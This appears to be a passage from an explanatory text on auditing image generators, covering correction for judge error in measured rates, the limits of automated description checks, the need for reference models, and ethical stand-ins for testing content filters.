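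Judges make mistakes, and the mistakes matter most when a concept is rare. If a judge recognizes a share s of the pictures that show the style and wrongly accepts a share f of those that don't, then

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (s − f)

Suppose the volunteers in the Marrow case recognize 85% of genuine examples and wrongly accept 1.5% of other pictures. The bare generator had 3 successes in 200, a measured rate of 1.5%. Wrong acceptances alone would produce that rate, so the estimated true rate is zero. Correcting for the same errors raises the 62% from the recovery test to about 72%, which doesn't change the conclusion.

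Automated judges need the same check. Urman and colleagues inspected 150 pictures alongside their automated descriptions and found no description that added cultural content missing from the picture. If the sample was representative, such additions probably affect fewer than 2% of descriptions. But the researchers call the check informal, and it provides little evidence of how often the descriptions left something out.

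Good reference models are rare. *No Safe Dose* identifies proprietary data and differences in how developers train their models as the main obstacles to linking training data to unsafe output. If the investigator had a copy of the generator from just before later training, and that copy drew Marrow's style from her name, this would show that later training caused the loss, without the recovery test or the data search. An unrelated open model can't replace that copy, though it is enough for testing a reviser.

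Law and ethics rule out some tests, which is why Creţu and colleagues used stand-ins such as Sprigatito instead of trying to generate child sexual abuse material. A stand-in can show how filtering works, but a developer may protect against the real material with extra layers that a harmless concept never triggers. Ethical limits can also make results harder to check. Urman and colleagues published their prompts and code but withheld the pictures to avoid spreading stereotypes, so other researchers can't judge those pictures themselves.
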